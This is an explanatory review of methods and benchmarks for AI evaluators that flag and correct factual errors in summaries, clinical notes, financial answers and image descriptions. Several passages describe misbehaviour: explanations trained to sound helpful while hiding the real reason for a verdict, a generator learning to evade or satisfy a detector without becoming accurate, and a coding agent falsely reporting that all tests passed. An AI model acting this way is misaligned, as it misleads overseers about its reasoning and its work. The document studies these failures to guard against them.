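Some of the improvement may not be real. Before training, Cheah and colleagues recorded which additions changed each model's decisions, and they didn't update the records as the model changed. They acknowledge that the trained model's decisions may have drifted towards the old records, which would raise the score without making the explanations more honest. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, which could leave a reviewer with less to check.

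None of the tasks involved checking a summary against a document, but the test is easy to adapt. A builder could add "The trial's sponsor has approved this summary" to the evaluator's prompt. If the evaluator then stops flagging the relapse claim and explains that the notice supports it, the explanation omits the real reason. A builder can change the source to test whether the verdict depends on the right evidence, and add a hint like this to test whether it also depends on something irrelevant.

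Rewarding helpful explanations could train a model to hide its reasons. Cheah and colleagues make this criticism of MARIO, an earlier method that, much like FaithLens, rewards explanations for leading another model to the correct answer. Suppose an evaluator accepts a different claim because the sponsor approved it, and the notice happens to support that claim. "I accepted this because the sponsor approved it" would be honest, but it might make the novice less likely to accept a correct verdict. A polished reason from the notice would be more likely to earn the reward, even if it had played no part in the decision.

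## Checking the suggested correction

Corrections need a separate test because they can be wrong even when the flag and the explanation are right. For example, an evaluator can correctly flag "421" in the drug-trial sentence and explain that the notice gives a different figure, but then propose "214", which is also false.

A good correction removes the error, adds no new one, keeps what the source supports and changes little else. "The trial enrolled 412 patients at ten hospitals and researchers expect the drug to cut relapses" fixes both original errors but wrongly changes the number of hospitals from nine to ten. "The trial enrolled 412 patients and researchers expect the drug to cut relapses" has no errors but leaves out the nine hospitals. A complete rewrite might be accurate, but a reviewer would have to check every word again.

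### Deleting, replacing and hedging

An evaluator can delete a wrong passage, replace it, or hedge it by making the claim less certain.

| Method | Wrong number | Forecast stated as fact |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | "The trial enrolled patients": true, but the size of the trial is gone | No mention of relapses: true, but the forecast is gone |
| Replace | "412 patients": correct | "Researchers expect the drug to cut relapses": correct |
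| Hedge | "Reportedly 421 patients": still wrong | "The drug may cut relapses": close, but weaker than the notice |

Replacement works best here because the notice contains the right wording. If the summary had "nine German hospitals", deleting "German" would be better, since the notice doesn't name a country. Hedging makes sense only when the source itself is uncertain.

Dropping a hedge can be a serious error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an audit of roughly 100 clinicians' notes against transcripts of the consultations. One category, "hardened uncertainty", covers cases where the transcript hedges but the note is definite, much like the claim about relapses. The audit found 163 such cases and graded 93 (57%) as serious enough to affect the understanding or management of the patient. Unsupported statements were more common, at 347, but only 102 (29%) were that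 serious.

An evaluator can also choose how to correct an error based on its type. In *PFME*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2024) built an editor that uses FAVA's six error types. It replaces wrong entities and relations, deletes contradictory sentences and invented claims, and leaves subjective or unverifiable text in place with a warning.

### How deletion can raise a factuality score

A common way to test an editor is to compute a factuality score such as FActScore before and after the edit. The gain is the second score minus the first. For example, a text that makes ten claims, eight of which the source supports, has a FActScore of 80%.

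| Edit | Supported claims left | False claims left | Score | Original supported claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 80% | 8 of 8 |
| Correct the two false claims | 10 | 0 | 100% | 8 of 8 |
| Delete the two false claims | 8 | 0 | 100% | 8 of 8 |
| Delete the two false claims and four true ones | 4 | 0 | 100% | 4 of 8 |
| Delete only four true claims | 4 | 2 | 67% | 4 of 8 |

Three different edits get 100%, including one that deletes half of the good content. The score drops only when an editor deletes true claims and leaves false ones in. A tester can fix most of this problem by also reporting the share of supported claims that survive the edit, shown in the last column.

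A check for lost content should compare the edited text with the original, one claim at a time, because an LLM judge may fail to detect that something is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* calls this weakness "omission blindness".

FAVA's editing test, now of historical interest, used this kind of score. Mishra and colleagues had several editors correct biographies written by ChatGPT and two versions of Alpaca, an early open model. The table shows the change in FActScore, in points.

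| Editor | ChatGPT texts | Alpaca 13B texts | Alpaca 7B texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before editing | 66.7 | 42.5 | 38.8 |
| FAVA | +3.3 | +9.3 | +4.4 |
| ChatGPT with search | −4.0 | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| ChatGPT | −8.1 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Llama2-Chat with search | −8.0 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| Llama2-Chat | −14.1 | −19.8 | −20.2 |

FAVA was the only editor that improved all three sets, while ChatGPT without search made all of them worse. Mishra and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT labelled too many statements as contradictory or subjective, so it may have removed true claims while missing false ones, as in the last row of the ten-claim example.

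FAVA's gain also depended on its search results. In the retrieval test described earlier, better-chosen passages more than quadrupled the gain. But a gain in FActScore doesn't show how many supported claims FAVA deleted. A human evaluation of 50 outputs offers some reassurance. People checked the edits against the retrieved documents, and FAVA scored 46.3% higher than ChatGPT with search.

Deng and colleagues reported a much larger gain of 16.2 points on Alpaca 13B biographies. For this test, they had the editor delete subjective and unverifiable statements, which it normally leaves in place with a warning, because FActScore counts them as unsupported. The deletions probably account for some of the gain, and they make the result a poor guide to how the editor would perform in normal use.

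The scores aren't comparable between the two papers either. The unedited Alpaca 13B biographies scored 42.5 in one paper and 49.5 in the other, and the unedited ChatGPT biographies scored 66.7 and 76.0. These differences of 7 to 9 points are about as large as FAVA's best gain. Both papers took the biographies from the same benchmark, so the differences probably come from the scoring set-up.

### Size of the edit and human acceptance

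Counting the words an editor deletes and adds is an easy way to spot unnecessary rewriting. Krishna and colleagues did this for the summaries they used to evaluate GenAudit. About 40 of every 1,000 words in those summaries were wrong.

| Editor | Deleted per 1,000 words | Added per 1,000 words | Share of flagged words that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 (GenAudit's main model) | 17 | 2 | 95% |
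| Flan-T5-XL | 14 | 1 | 74% |
| Mistral-7B | 31 | 2 | 45% |
| FAVA | 18 | 4 | 31% |
| GPT-4 with four examples | 57 | 88 | 29% |

GPT-4 added 88 words per 1,000, which is a concern because each one could introduce a new error. But a small edit can still be bad. FAVA and Flan-UL2 deleted almost the same amount of text, yet most of the words FAVA flagged had been correct.

The size of an edit also doesn't show whether the new words are right. A program can't easily check them against a reference, because the evaluator and the annotator may have replaced slightly different spans. Krishna and colleagues therefore asked people to accept or reject GenAudit's edits, and these reviewers accepted 78.18% of the replacements.

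The overall acceptance rate for GenAudit's suggested corrections is well below its 95% precision at finding wrong words, so proposing the right replacement is harder than spotting the error. The acceptance rate was 89% for summaries of medical conversations, 78% for news and 60% for Reddit posts. Across generators, it ranged from 40% for Mistral-7B to 100% for Llama2-70B.

These differences may be mostly noise. The percentages are consistent with as few as 55 replacements, 43 of them accepted. With a sample that small, the true overall acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 87%.

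The 78% also leaves out deletions, even though GenAudit deleted about nine words for every one it added. Annotators had to accept any edit that fixed a real error, so they could accept the deletion of "421" even though the notice gives the right number. A stricter test would check both whether each edit fixes the error and whether the source could have supplied a better correction.

### MEDEC

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) tests correction in clinical notes. Each of the benchmark's 3,848 texts is either correct or contains one inserted error in the diagnosis, treatment, drug, next step in care or organism causing the disease. The evaluator has to decide whether a text contains an error and, if so, identify the sentence and rewrite it.

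Most of the texts come from medical exam questions, where annotators wrote a wrong answer into the patient's story. The other 488 are real notes from three hospital systems. Medical students put errors into half of them, and each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note.

MEDEC provides no source document, so the evaluator has to rely on medical knowledge and the rest of the note. In one example, a patient has a double apical impulse, a sign felt over the heart. The note gives the diagnosis as aortic stenosis, and the reference correction changes it to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. MEDEC therefore tests factuality more than faithfulness, and its scores may not predict how well an evaluator checks a summary against a document.

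The right answer can also be debatable. One note describes a woman with heartburn and anaemia who is given a stool test, and the reference correction is to refer her for an endoscopy instead. Of the two doctors who did the same task for comparison, one judged the note correct and the other asked for an HPV test. They agreed on whether there was an error in only 69% of the 242 notes they both reviewed.

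### Why matching words can mislead

MEDEC scores a correction by its similarity to the reference sentence. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, BERTScore compares words by meaning, and BLEURT is a model trained to predict human ratings. MEDEC averages the three to get the overall correction score. HAD's correction F1 also measures word overlap.

Suppose the reference is "The trial enrolled 412 patients at nine hospitals." The ROUGE-1 scores below are F1 values.

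| Proposed correction | Right? | Shared words | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The trial enrolled 421 patients at nine hospitals." | No | 7 of 8 | 0.88 |
| "The trial took in 412 people across nine hospitals." | Yes | 5 of 9 | 0.59 |

The first "correction" is the original error, but it scores higher than an accurate paraphrase. Similarly, in MEDEC, the correction "X-linked agammaglobulinemia" gets less credit when the reference is "Bruton agammaglobulinemia", another name for the same disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected errors better than any other model in the original test but had the lowest correction score, partly because it added long explanations. One of the two doctors also lost marks for writing longer corrections.

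Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuards*, try to address this by giving extra weight to important medical terms:

score = α × share of the reference's keywords present + (1 − α) × average similarity

Here α sets how much the keywords count. With "412" as the only keyword, α set to 0.5, and ROUGE-1 used in place of the average similarity, the uncorrected sentence scores 0.44 and the paraphrase scores 0.79, so the paraphrase correctly ranks higher.

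The two scores can rank models differently. With a plain prompt, Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro, a 2025 model, averaged 0.61 on similarity and Llama-3.3-70B averaged 0.40. On the keyword score, Doubao got 0.22 and Llama 0.36, which suggests that many of Doubao's corrections resembled the reference but lacked its keywords.

Checking for exact keywords also causes errors, since "X-linked" would still fail to match "Bruton" and "The trial did not enrol 412 patients" would pass. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), whose *Medmarks* collects medical benchmarks including MEDEC, also object that word overlap fails on synonyms and abbreviations. For open-ended tasks they mostly use two LLM judges. They found that some judges had enough medical knowledge to correct a poor reference answer. This helps when the judge is right, but it means the judge isn't always grading against the reference.

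### Newer MEDEC scores

Later studies improved the prompts or the way models work together. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025) gave each model the ten most similar examples from the training set. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) had a model rewrite the instructions repeatedly and tested only whether models could tell if a note contained an error.

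In Ma and colleagues' system, two copies of a model look for the error separately. If their answers differ, a third copy reads their reasons and decides. Another copy then writes the correction.

| System | Error or no error | Right sentence | Correction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 79.6 | 65.9 | 45.3 |
| Doctor 2 | 71.6 | 66.8 | 71.2 |
| o1-preview, plain prompt | 67.5 | 61.4 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4.1, similar examples | 72.9 | 70.4 | 67.1 |
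| GPT-5, similar examples | 74.1 | 69.8 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5, rewritten instructions | 78.5 | – | – |
| MedGuards with Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro | 77.0 | 71.6 | 71.7 |

The first two columns show accuracy, and all figures are percentages. The MedGuards correction score is the average of its three similarity scores. These are the newest results for each approach, but the models date from 2025 or earlier, so stronger ones may do better.

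MedGuards matches the better doctor's correction score, although the doctors reviewed only 569 of the 925 test notes. It also finds the right sentence more often than either doctor, partly because of its output format. The model writes out the faulty sentence, and a program finds the closest match in the note. When Ma and colleagues asked for the sentence number instead, accuracy fell from 61% to 36% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 54% to 29% for GPT-4o-mini.

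GPT-5 given similar examples was better than GPT-4.1 at detecting whether a note had an error but worse at correcting it. A detection score is therefore a poor basis for choosing a correction model, especially because MEDEC scores corrections only when both the system and the reference supply one. The correction score leaves out errors the model missed, and the same selection effect distorts scores for explanations.

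The correction score also leaves out harm to correct notes. GPT-4.1 flagged 27.7% of the correct notes without examples in its prompt, and 21.1%, or about 95 of 450, with similar examples. If a system applies corrections automatically, each false alarm could put an error into a note that had none.

*MEDIC* (2024) points out that MEDEC also has only one error per note, and *MedErrBench* (2026) criticises it for covering one language and a narrow range of errors. MedErrBench covers English, Arabic and Chinese. On its Chinese notes, MedGuards with DeepSeek-V3 correctly judged whether there was an error 81.5% of the time but found the right sentence only 42.0% of the time.

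### Does precise feedback improve the correction?

The model that makes a correction could receive only an instruction to fix the text, or a report that identifies the wrong words, with the reason they are wrong and the evidence. A detect-critique-refine system takes the second approach by finding an error, describing it, and then using the description to revise the text. For the claim about relapses, the description would include the fact that the notice contains only a forecast, which is nearly enough information to write the correction.

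Ahmed and colleagues tested part of this idea by telling GPT-4.1 which sentence contained the error. Its correction score rose from 67.1% to 72.2%. Knowing the location probably helps, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Even an unchanged copy of the sentence with the error shares most of its words with the reference, so some of the gain may come from choosing the right sentence to edit rather than from editing it better. The second test also included errors that GPT-4.1 had missed on its own, which are probably harder to correct and may have lowered the second score.

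Reasons may also help a system correct errors. In MedGuards, Ma and colleagues compared a simple vote with a third model that read the other two models' reasons. Reading the reasons raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at finding the wrong sentence from 47.4% to 53.5%, and its ROUGE-1 score for corrections from 0.41 to 0.57. Ma and colleagues didn't test whether the reasons would help an editor that already knew which sentence was wrong.

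The FAVA experiment provides the best evidence that source passages help. Adding search results improved ChatGPT's edits by 1.3 to 4.1 points and Llama's by 6.1 to 25.9 points. This makes sense, because an editor told that a number is wrong still has to find the correct one somewhere. Even with search, though, both models' edits lowered the score of the ChatGPT texts.

Precise feedback can also improve an evaluator's instructions. Myles and colleagues showed a second model the evaluator's mistakes, along with the sentence that was actually wrong and its correction, and had it rewrite the evaluator's prompt. GPT-5's accuracy at detecting errors rose from 66.9% to 78.5%. The researchers didn't compare this with feedback that gave only "right" or "wrong", so the gain may come more from repeated rewriting than from the detail.

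A builder could separate these effects by giving one editor the same faulty texts under five conditions:

- a bare instruction to fix the text
- the wrong words
- the wrong words and a true explanation
- the wrong words, a true explanation and the evidence sentence
- the wrong words and a false explanation

The last condition matters because a real evaluator will sometimes be wrong. If the explanation falsely states "The source says relapses rose", a careful editor should check the explanation against the notice and ignore it. An editor that follows every explanation might do very well in the other conditions and still be unsafe to use.

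### Correcting again and again

If a correction fails a check, the system can try again. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes a system that does this when answering questions about clinical notes. On the test set, 64.3% of its answers met all the requirements on the first attempt, and all did within five.

That result is weaker support for repeated correction than it sounds, because 94.9% of the failures on the test set were answers of the wrong length. A program can count words perfectly and give the model exact feedback on what to change, but it can't check with the same certainty whether "the drug cut relapses" agrees with the notice.

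If the check is unreliable, repeated attempts can make a bad correction more likely to pass. Suppose an evaluator wrongly approves 10% of bad corrections, and the editor writes five bad ones in a row. If the evaluator's errors are independent, the probability that it approves at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The system would stop at the first approved correction and report success.

Repeated correction can also lead to unnecessary edits. The system in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* was supposed to fix only the serious problems in each note, using minimal edits, and then check the result. Notes from one collection averaged 10.7 serious problems and 19.4 problems of any severity, and they received 18.7 edits on average. A serious problem may need several edits, but the number of edits is close to the total number of problems, so the system may have been fixing minor ones as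 well.

### When one model edits and approves

A wrong correction is most likely to be approved when the same model writes and checks it. If the model has wrongly learned that the drug works, it may leave "the drug cut relapses" unchanged and then approve its own edit. The check repeats the original mistake, so the approval is little evidence that the corrected text is accurate.

PFME has a related problem because it edits a text sentence by sentence and treats the sentences it has already edited as trustworthy evidence for the next ones. If it wrongly changed "421" to "214" in the first sentence, it could later change an accurate mention of 412 patients to match. Using only the original source as evidence would avoid this.

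A separate evaluator is safer, but the choice of evaluator can change the result. In *FRED*, Tan, Huang and Wu (2025) inserted errors into answers about company finances and had several models correct them. Three other models then scored the corrected answers against the source.

| Editor | Score from GPT-4 Turbo | Score from o3-mini | Score from Llama Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 91.0 | 94.5 | 90.4 |
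| Phi-4, fine-tuned | 91.4 | 84.6 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 72.9 | 82.5 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40.1 | 41.1 | 41.8 |
| No editing | 40.1 | 40.4 | 43.8 |

Phi-4 was the best detector of faulty answers, with an F1 of 97.5% against 90.3% for o3. Its edits were level with o3's when GPT-4 Turbo judged them, but about 10 points behind when o3-mini did. GPT-4.1 mini had a detection F1 of 77.8%, yet its edits hardly changed the scores. It often detected wrong answers but apparently couldn't work out the right figure.

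The judge that gave o3 its largest lead was o3-mini, a smaller model from the same family. It may have favoured reasoning similar to its own or made the same mistakes as o3. But o3-mini also gave Qwen3-14B higher grades than the other judges did, so it may have been better at checking arithmetic. The study has no human grades to test either explanation.

A builder can reduce these risks by choosing a checker from a different model family and giving it only the source and the edited text, without mentioning the correction. Comparing the original and edited text by program, as GenAudit does, catches any change the editor didn't report. People should review a sample of the approved corrections as well as the rejected ones, because any bad correction the checker missed will be among those it approved.

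## Using the evaluator in human review, in training and in new domains

An evaluator's output is useful only if people respond to it well. A reviewer may accept a false alarm, or read less carefully because nothing is highlighted, so the reviewer and the evaluator need to be tested together.

### GenAudit's user study

Krishna and colleagues tested whether GenAudit helps people find errors in summaries of news articles. They gave 23 candidates a trial task and kept the four who did best. In each later task, a user had three minutes to check each of two summaries against its article. One summary came with GenAudit's evidence and suggested edits, and the other came with neither.

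GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the summaries. Normally only about 1% of the words in its summaries are wrong, so the researchers had it insert extra errors, which also gave them an answer key. They prompted it to make subtle changes of five or six words at most, such as replacing one person in the article with another.

Four users checked 96 summaries, half of them with GenAudit. They found 62.2% of the wrong words without the tool and 79.4% with it. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.02), but with so few users it's hard to tell how much the benefit varies from person to person. These four had also outperformed 19 others at the same task. Weaker checkers might gain more from the tool, or it might mislead them more often.

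Krishna and colleagues don't report how often users changed correct words, so it isn't clear whether people did this more with the tool. They also don't separate the errors GenAudit flagged from those it missed. Suppose GenAudit flagged 55% of the wrong words, which is its recall on natural errors in news summaries, and the users accepted every flag. To reach 79.4% overall, they would have had to find about 54% of the rest, which is less than the 62.2% they found unaided. They may have searched unflagged text less carefully, or the errors GenAudit missed may have been harder for people to find too.

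GenAudit also shows evidence for sentences it doesn't flag, which makes them easier to check. In the separate human evaluation, this evidence was enough to judge 86% of summary sentences. The user study can't show whether the tool saves time, because everyone had the same three minutes.

### Critiques of summaries and code

Two studies at OpenAI tested written critiques instead of highlights and edits. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. Some summaries contained a flaw that a person had inserted to mislead readers, and people with critiques also found these 50% more often.

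The flaws included omissions, so the gain covers more than unsupported statements. In one example, a summary that places a story in a medieval kingdom was criticized for not mentioning that the setting is a video game.

The model had to write a critique even when a summary was perfect, so some critiques were bound to have no real flaw to report. Saunders and colleagues also trained the model to estimate whether a summary had any flaw and whether a given critique was valid and helpful. A review tool could use these estimates to determine when to request a critique and which critiques to hide.

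In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied reviews of computer code. Their model, CriticGPT, quotes parts of a program and comments on the problems in them. To create known errors, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

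Other contractors then reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program. CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT with a suitable prompt each caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The human reviewers wrote fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the programming library involved.

In another condition, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments and could edit, delete or add to them. These teams wrote more complete reviews than contractors alone and caught about as many bugs as the model alone. They also reported fewer invented bugs than the model, probably because they often deleted its comments.

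Longer critiques tend to cover more real bugs but also contain more invented ones and more trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues control this by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest score:

score = predicted human rating + length weight × number of quoted passages

A higher length weight favours critiques that raise more points, so it plays much the same role as GenAudit's threshold.

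### Do reviewers rely on the tool too much?

Reviewers can over-trust a tool by accepting its false alarms or by assuming that unmarked text is correct. The OpenAI studies provide limited evidence of this. Saunders and colleagues found that people given a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in total than unaided people. The number of critiques they used was about equal to the number of flaws unaided people found, so they must have found only about half as many flaws by themselves. In the study of code, contractors often kept or deleted the model's comments but less often added their own.

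Neither pattern proves over-trust, because people have less to add when a model has already listed the obvious problems. But McAleese and colleagues warn that invented bugs could lead reviewers into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Explanations may not prevent this, since *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) found that existing models' justifications did little to help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

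A team can measure over-trust directly by having some reviewers check texts with the tool and others check the same texts without it. The results need sorting by whether the tool was right:

| Passage | Tool's output | Sign of over-trust |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Flagged | None, as reviewers should correct more of these with the tool |
| Wrong | Not flagged | Reviewers find fewer of these with the tool than without it |
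| Correct | Flagged | Reviewers change more of these with the tool than without it |
| Correct | Not flagged | None, as reviewers should leave these alone in both cases |

A third group could see the highlights without explanations, which would show whether explanations increase or reduce over-trust. The test texts should contain about as many errors as real ones do, because a reviewer who expects an error in every summary will probably read more carefully than one who hasn't seen an error in hours.

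### Setting the threshold from the costs

The best flagging threshold depends on how much missed errors and false alarms cost. Suppose a publisher checks 1,000 summaries that contain 100 errors. A false alarm takes a reviewer two minutes to dismiss, which costs £2. An error that reaches readers costs an average of £30 in corrections and complaints.

total cost = missed errors × £30 + false alarms × £2

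The publisher tries three thresholds on summaries with known errors:

| Setting | Errors missed | False alarms | Cost of missed errors | Cost of false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags little | 50 | 10 | £1,500 | £20 | £1,520 |
| Middle | 25 | 150 | £750 | £300 | £1,050 |
| Flags a lot | 15 | 600 | £450 | £1,200 | £1,650 |

The middle setting is cheapest. The highest setting would catch ten more errors but add 450 false alarms, so each extra error would cost £90 to find. That is more than the £30 of harm it would prevent, but it would be worth paying if a missed error cost £200.

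If the evaluator gives a probability p that a passage is wrong, the publisher can calculate the threshold directly. The expected cost is p × £30 if the passage is left unflagged and (1 − p) × £2 if it is flagged, so flagging is cheaper when p is above 2 ÷ (2 + 30), or about 6%. This works only if the probability is calibrated, meaning that about 6% of passages with a score of 6% are wrong. The formula doesn't apply to the token probabilities behind GenAudit's threshold, because they measure confidence in the next word.

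The calculation also assumes that reviewers dismiss every false alarm. If they wrongly accept one in ten, and each one adds a £30 error to the text, the average cost of a false alarm rises from £2 to £5. The middle setting would then cost £1,500 and the lowest £1,550, so the middle setting would lose most of its advantage. A publisher therefore needs the results of the over-trust test before choosing a threshold.

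The best setting also changes when the generator improves. If the generator made 10 errors instead of 100, and the number of false alarms stayed roughly the same, the lowest setting would cost about £170 and the middle one £375.

Readers can make the same kind of comparison using published results. Based on the figures given earlier, raising GenAudit's threshold is worthwhile only if missing a wrong word is more than about 4.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

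Bai and colleagues defend InFi-Checker's false alarms by arguing that missed errors are usually much worse. This trade-off looks very good on InFi-Check-FG, where about half of the texts are faulty. The Qwen version caught 40 more faulty texts than DeepSeek-V3.2 and raised only 15 more false alarms. But if just 5% of texts were faulty and both models kept the same error rates, then for every 1,000 texts InFi-Checker would catch seven or eight more faulty ones and raise 57 more false alarms.

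### What the checks cost

InFi-Checker and FaithLens are much cheaper to run than the large commercial models in the same tests. The table converts the reported totals into costs per 1,000 checks.

| Test | Trained evaluator | Prompted models |
|---|---|---|
| InFi-Check-FG | InFi-Checker: $7.50 to $8.50 | o3: $24; GPT-5: $46 |
| FaithLens's test claims | FaithLens: $0.08 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Think: $1; o3: $7.30; GPT-5.2: $12.75 |

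The rows aren't comparable, because InFi-Checker writes a full report on a text of several sentences, while FaithLens checks single claims. Speed may matter as much as price. The commercial models took about 50 seconds per text, somewhat longer than InFi-Checker. Both are fast enough for overnight checks but too slow for a live chat.

The cost figures for the trained evaluators assume a graphics processor that is always busy. At $0.80 an hour, renting one all day costs $19.20, even if it is idle most of the time. At the prices Si and colleagues report, FaithLens is cheaper than GPT-5.2 only above about 1,500 claims a day, and cheaper than DeepSeek-V3.2-Think only above about 19,000. These break-even points will change with newer models and prices.

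In human review, people cost far more than either kind of model. Krishna and colleagues paid their annotators about $25 an hour. At that rate, reviewing 1,000 summaries for three minutes each costs $1,250, and spending one minute to dismiss a false alarm costs about 50 times as much as a check by InFi-Checker. A more accurate evaluator is therefore usually worth a higher price if people review its flags. Running costs matter more in automatic uses that need very many checks, such as training.

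### Rewarding a generator for fixing its errors

A detector can also help train the generator to make fewer errors. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) use small detectors called probes, which read a language model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). Their generator is Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google that answers questions on subjects such as law and biology. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, labelled the probes' training examples with the help of web search, so the study tests factuality rather than faithfulness to a supplied document.

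The method has five steps:

1. As Gemma writes an answer, one probe locates the spans that make checkable claims.
2. A second probe estimates the probability that each claim is false.
3. If the probability is high enough, a separate prompt asks Gemma to keep, retract or correct the claim.
4. Two more probes grade the retractions and corrections. The reward is this grade multiplied by scores for readability and relevance.
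5. Reinforcement learning trains Gemma on these rewards.

For example, if Gemma gives a wrong birth year, it could earn a reward by expressing uncertainty about the year (a retraction) or by supplying the right one (a correction). Retractions are easier, so the researchers adjusted the training to aim for 60% corrections and 40% retractions.

The probes made this affordable. Grading the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

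The full system reduced false claims by 58%, choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction or retraction. The reduction had three parts:

| Source of the improvement | Reduction in false claims |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10 points |
| Corrections inserted during writing improve the rest of the answer | 35 points |
| Corrections and retractions fix the flagged claims | 13 points |

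The largest part of the reduction came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing. With the same probes and inserted corrections, untrained Gemma achieved a reduction of about 31%, so a developer could get roughly half of the benefit without reinforcement learning.

The probes caught 56% of Gemma's false claims. Gemma fixed 22% of those, retracted 36% and handled the other 42% badly. Overall, it fixed or retracted only about a third of its false claims.

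With 256 attempts to choose from, the probes also picked successful responses nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma did when it gave each attempt a written rating from 1 to 10. Gemma's activations therefore contained useful information about errors that its written ratings didn't reflect. Saunders and colleagues had earlier suspected that large models may recognise flaws they don't describe in their critiques.

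### Learning to satisfy the detector

A generator trained against a detector may learn to score well without becoming more accurate. It could change its activations so that the probe no longer flags errors, or avoid making claims that anyone can check.

Prasad and colleagues guard against the first problem by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The trained model can affect that copy's activations only through the text it writes. To test for the second problem, they counted the checkable claims in each answer. The average was 63.6 before training and 63.4 after, so the model hadn't just become vaguer. With corrections inserted during writing, the average fell to 59.1, which suggests slightly more caution.

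These checks are encouraging, but the researchers acknowledge that longer training might still teach the model to evade the probes. Another weakness is that Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers. If Gemini wrongly accepts a certain kind of claim, the probes may learn to accept such claims, the generator may learn to make them, and the final grading would not catch them. Prasad and colleagues checked many of the labels by hand, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

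The same risk would arise if a developer used a document-based evaluator to reward summaries. For the drug trial, the generator might learn to write "The trial enrolled several hundred patients", which is safe but less useful than "412 patients". If the evaluator often missed forecasts stated as facts, the generator might learn to produce more of them. To catch either problem, the developer should keep a second evaluator out of training, count the supported details in each summary, and have people check fresh samples. If only the training evaluator's scores improve, the generator is probably learning that evaluator's weaknesses.

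### Financial tables and filings

Errors in financial text often involve numbers and dates, so for FRED, Tan and colleagues replaced FAVA's invented and subjective error types with numerical and temporal ones, which make up about half of the errors in their training data. The table shows F1 scores (%) on questions about company finances.

| Evaluator | Numerical errors | Temporal errors | Any error |
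|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, trained on 36,000 examples | 86.0 | 93.3 | 97.5 |
| Phi-4, trained on 8,000 examples | 71.4 | 85.7 | 96.7 |
| o3, prompted | 52.2 | 83.8 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, prompted | 23.5 | 24.6 | 77.8 |

The extra training data hardly changed Phi-4's ability to tell whether an answer contained an error, but it raised the score for numerical errors by almost 15 points. Like some other tests, this one used inserted errors, so Phi-4's lead may be smaller on natural ones.

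Results on general text may not carry over to finance. GPT-4.1 mini's edits raised the factuality score of faulty texts in FAVA's dataset from 34.4 to 66.9 but hardly improved the financial answers. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to weak numerical reasoning.

The correct figure may not appear in the source and may have to be calculated. Suppose a table gives a company's revenue as £80 million in 2024 and £92 million in 2025, and a summary states that revenue grew by 12%. Revenue grew by £12 million, which is 12 ÷ 80, or 15%. A useful report would cite both cells with their years and units, show the calculation and replace "12%" with "15%". The language model can choose the cells and the formula, but an ordinary program should do the arithmetic.

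### Images

*ZINA* (Wada, Matsuda and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors in image descriptions into six types: objects, attributes such as colour, numbers, visible text, relations such as left and right, and facts such as the name of a person or country. For the paper, 211 people marked the errors in 6,854 descriptions by 12 models.

ZINA splits the work between two models. The first lists the wrong words and the type of each error, and a program tags them in the description. The second model checks each tag and suggests a correction. Because the program copies the text, neither model can accidentally change the rest of the description. ZINA's detection F1 was 45.2%, compared with 21.9% for a single model trained to do everything at once and 29.4% for GPT-4o, now an old model. However, ZINA is slow and still misses many errors.

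All of these systems also received a detailed, human-written description of the image, because Wada and colleagues consider the image alone too unreliable for detecting errors. GPT-4o scored 27.0% with the description but no image, only about 2 points less than with both, so it seems to have relied mostly on comparing two texts. A company checking a new photograph wouldn't normally have such a description, so the scores probably overstate how well these systems would work in practice.

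Errors in image descriptions also tend to come in groups. If a model invents some apples, it may also describe their colour and position. Correcting the colour would be pointless, so an evaluator should link the errors and remove every claim about the apples. Instead of citing evidence sentences, it could outline the relevant part of the image, though this wouldn't work for objects that aren't there.

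Scoring a whole image description is a poor way to test corrections to it. On CLIP-S, which measures how well a description matches its image, ZINA scored 66.1 and GPT-4o 65.6. These scores were close because most of the words were the same. On a measure that compares only the edited words, ZINA scored 44.0 and GPT-4o 24.9.

### The files and tool outputs of coding agents

A coding agent edits files, runs commands and reports what it has done. An evaluator can check the report against the files and the command log, but both change as the agent works. Suppose an agent edits a billing program and then makes these claims:

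| Agent's claim | What the record shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "I changed the date format in the billing file." | The file's history contains that change | Supported |
| "All 42 tests passed." | 41 tests passed and one did not run | Contradicted |
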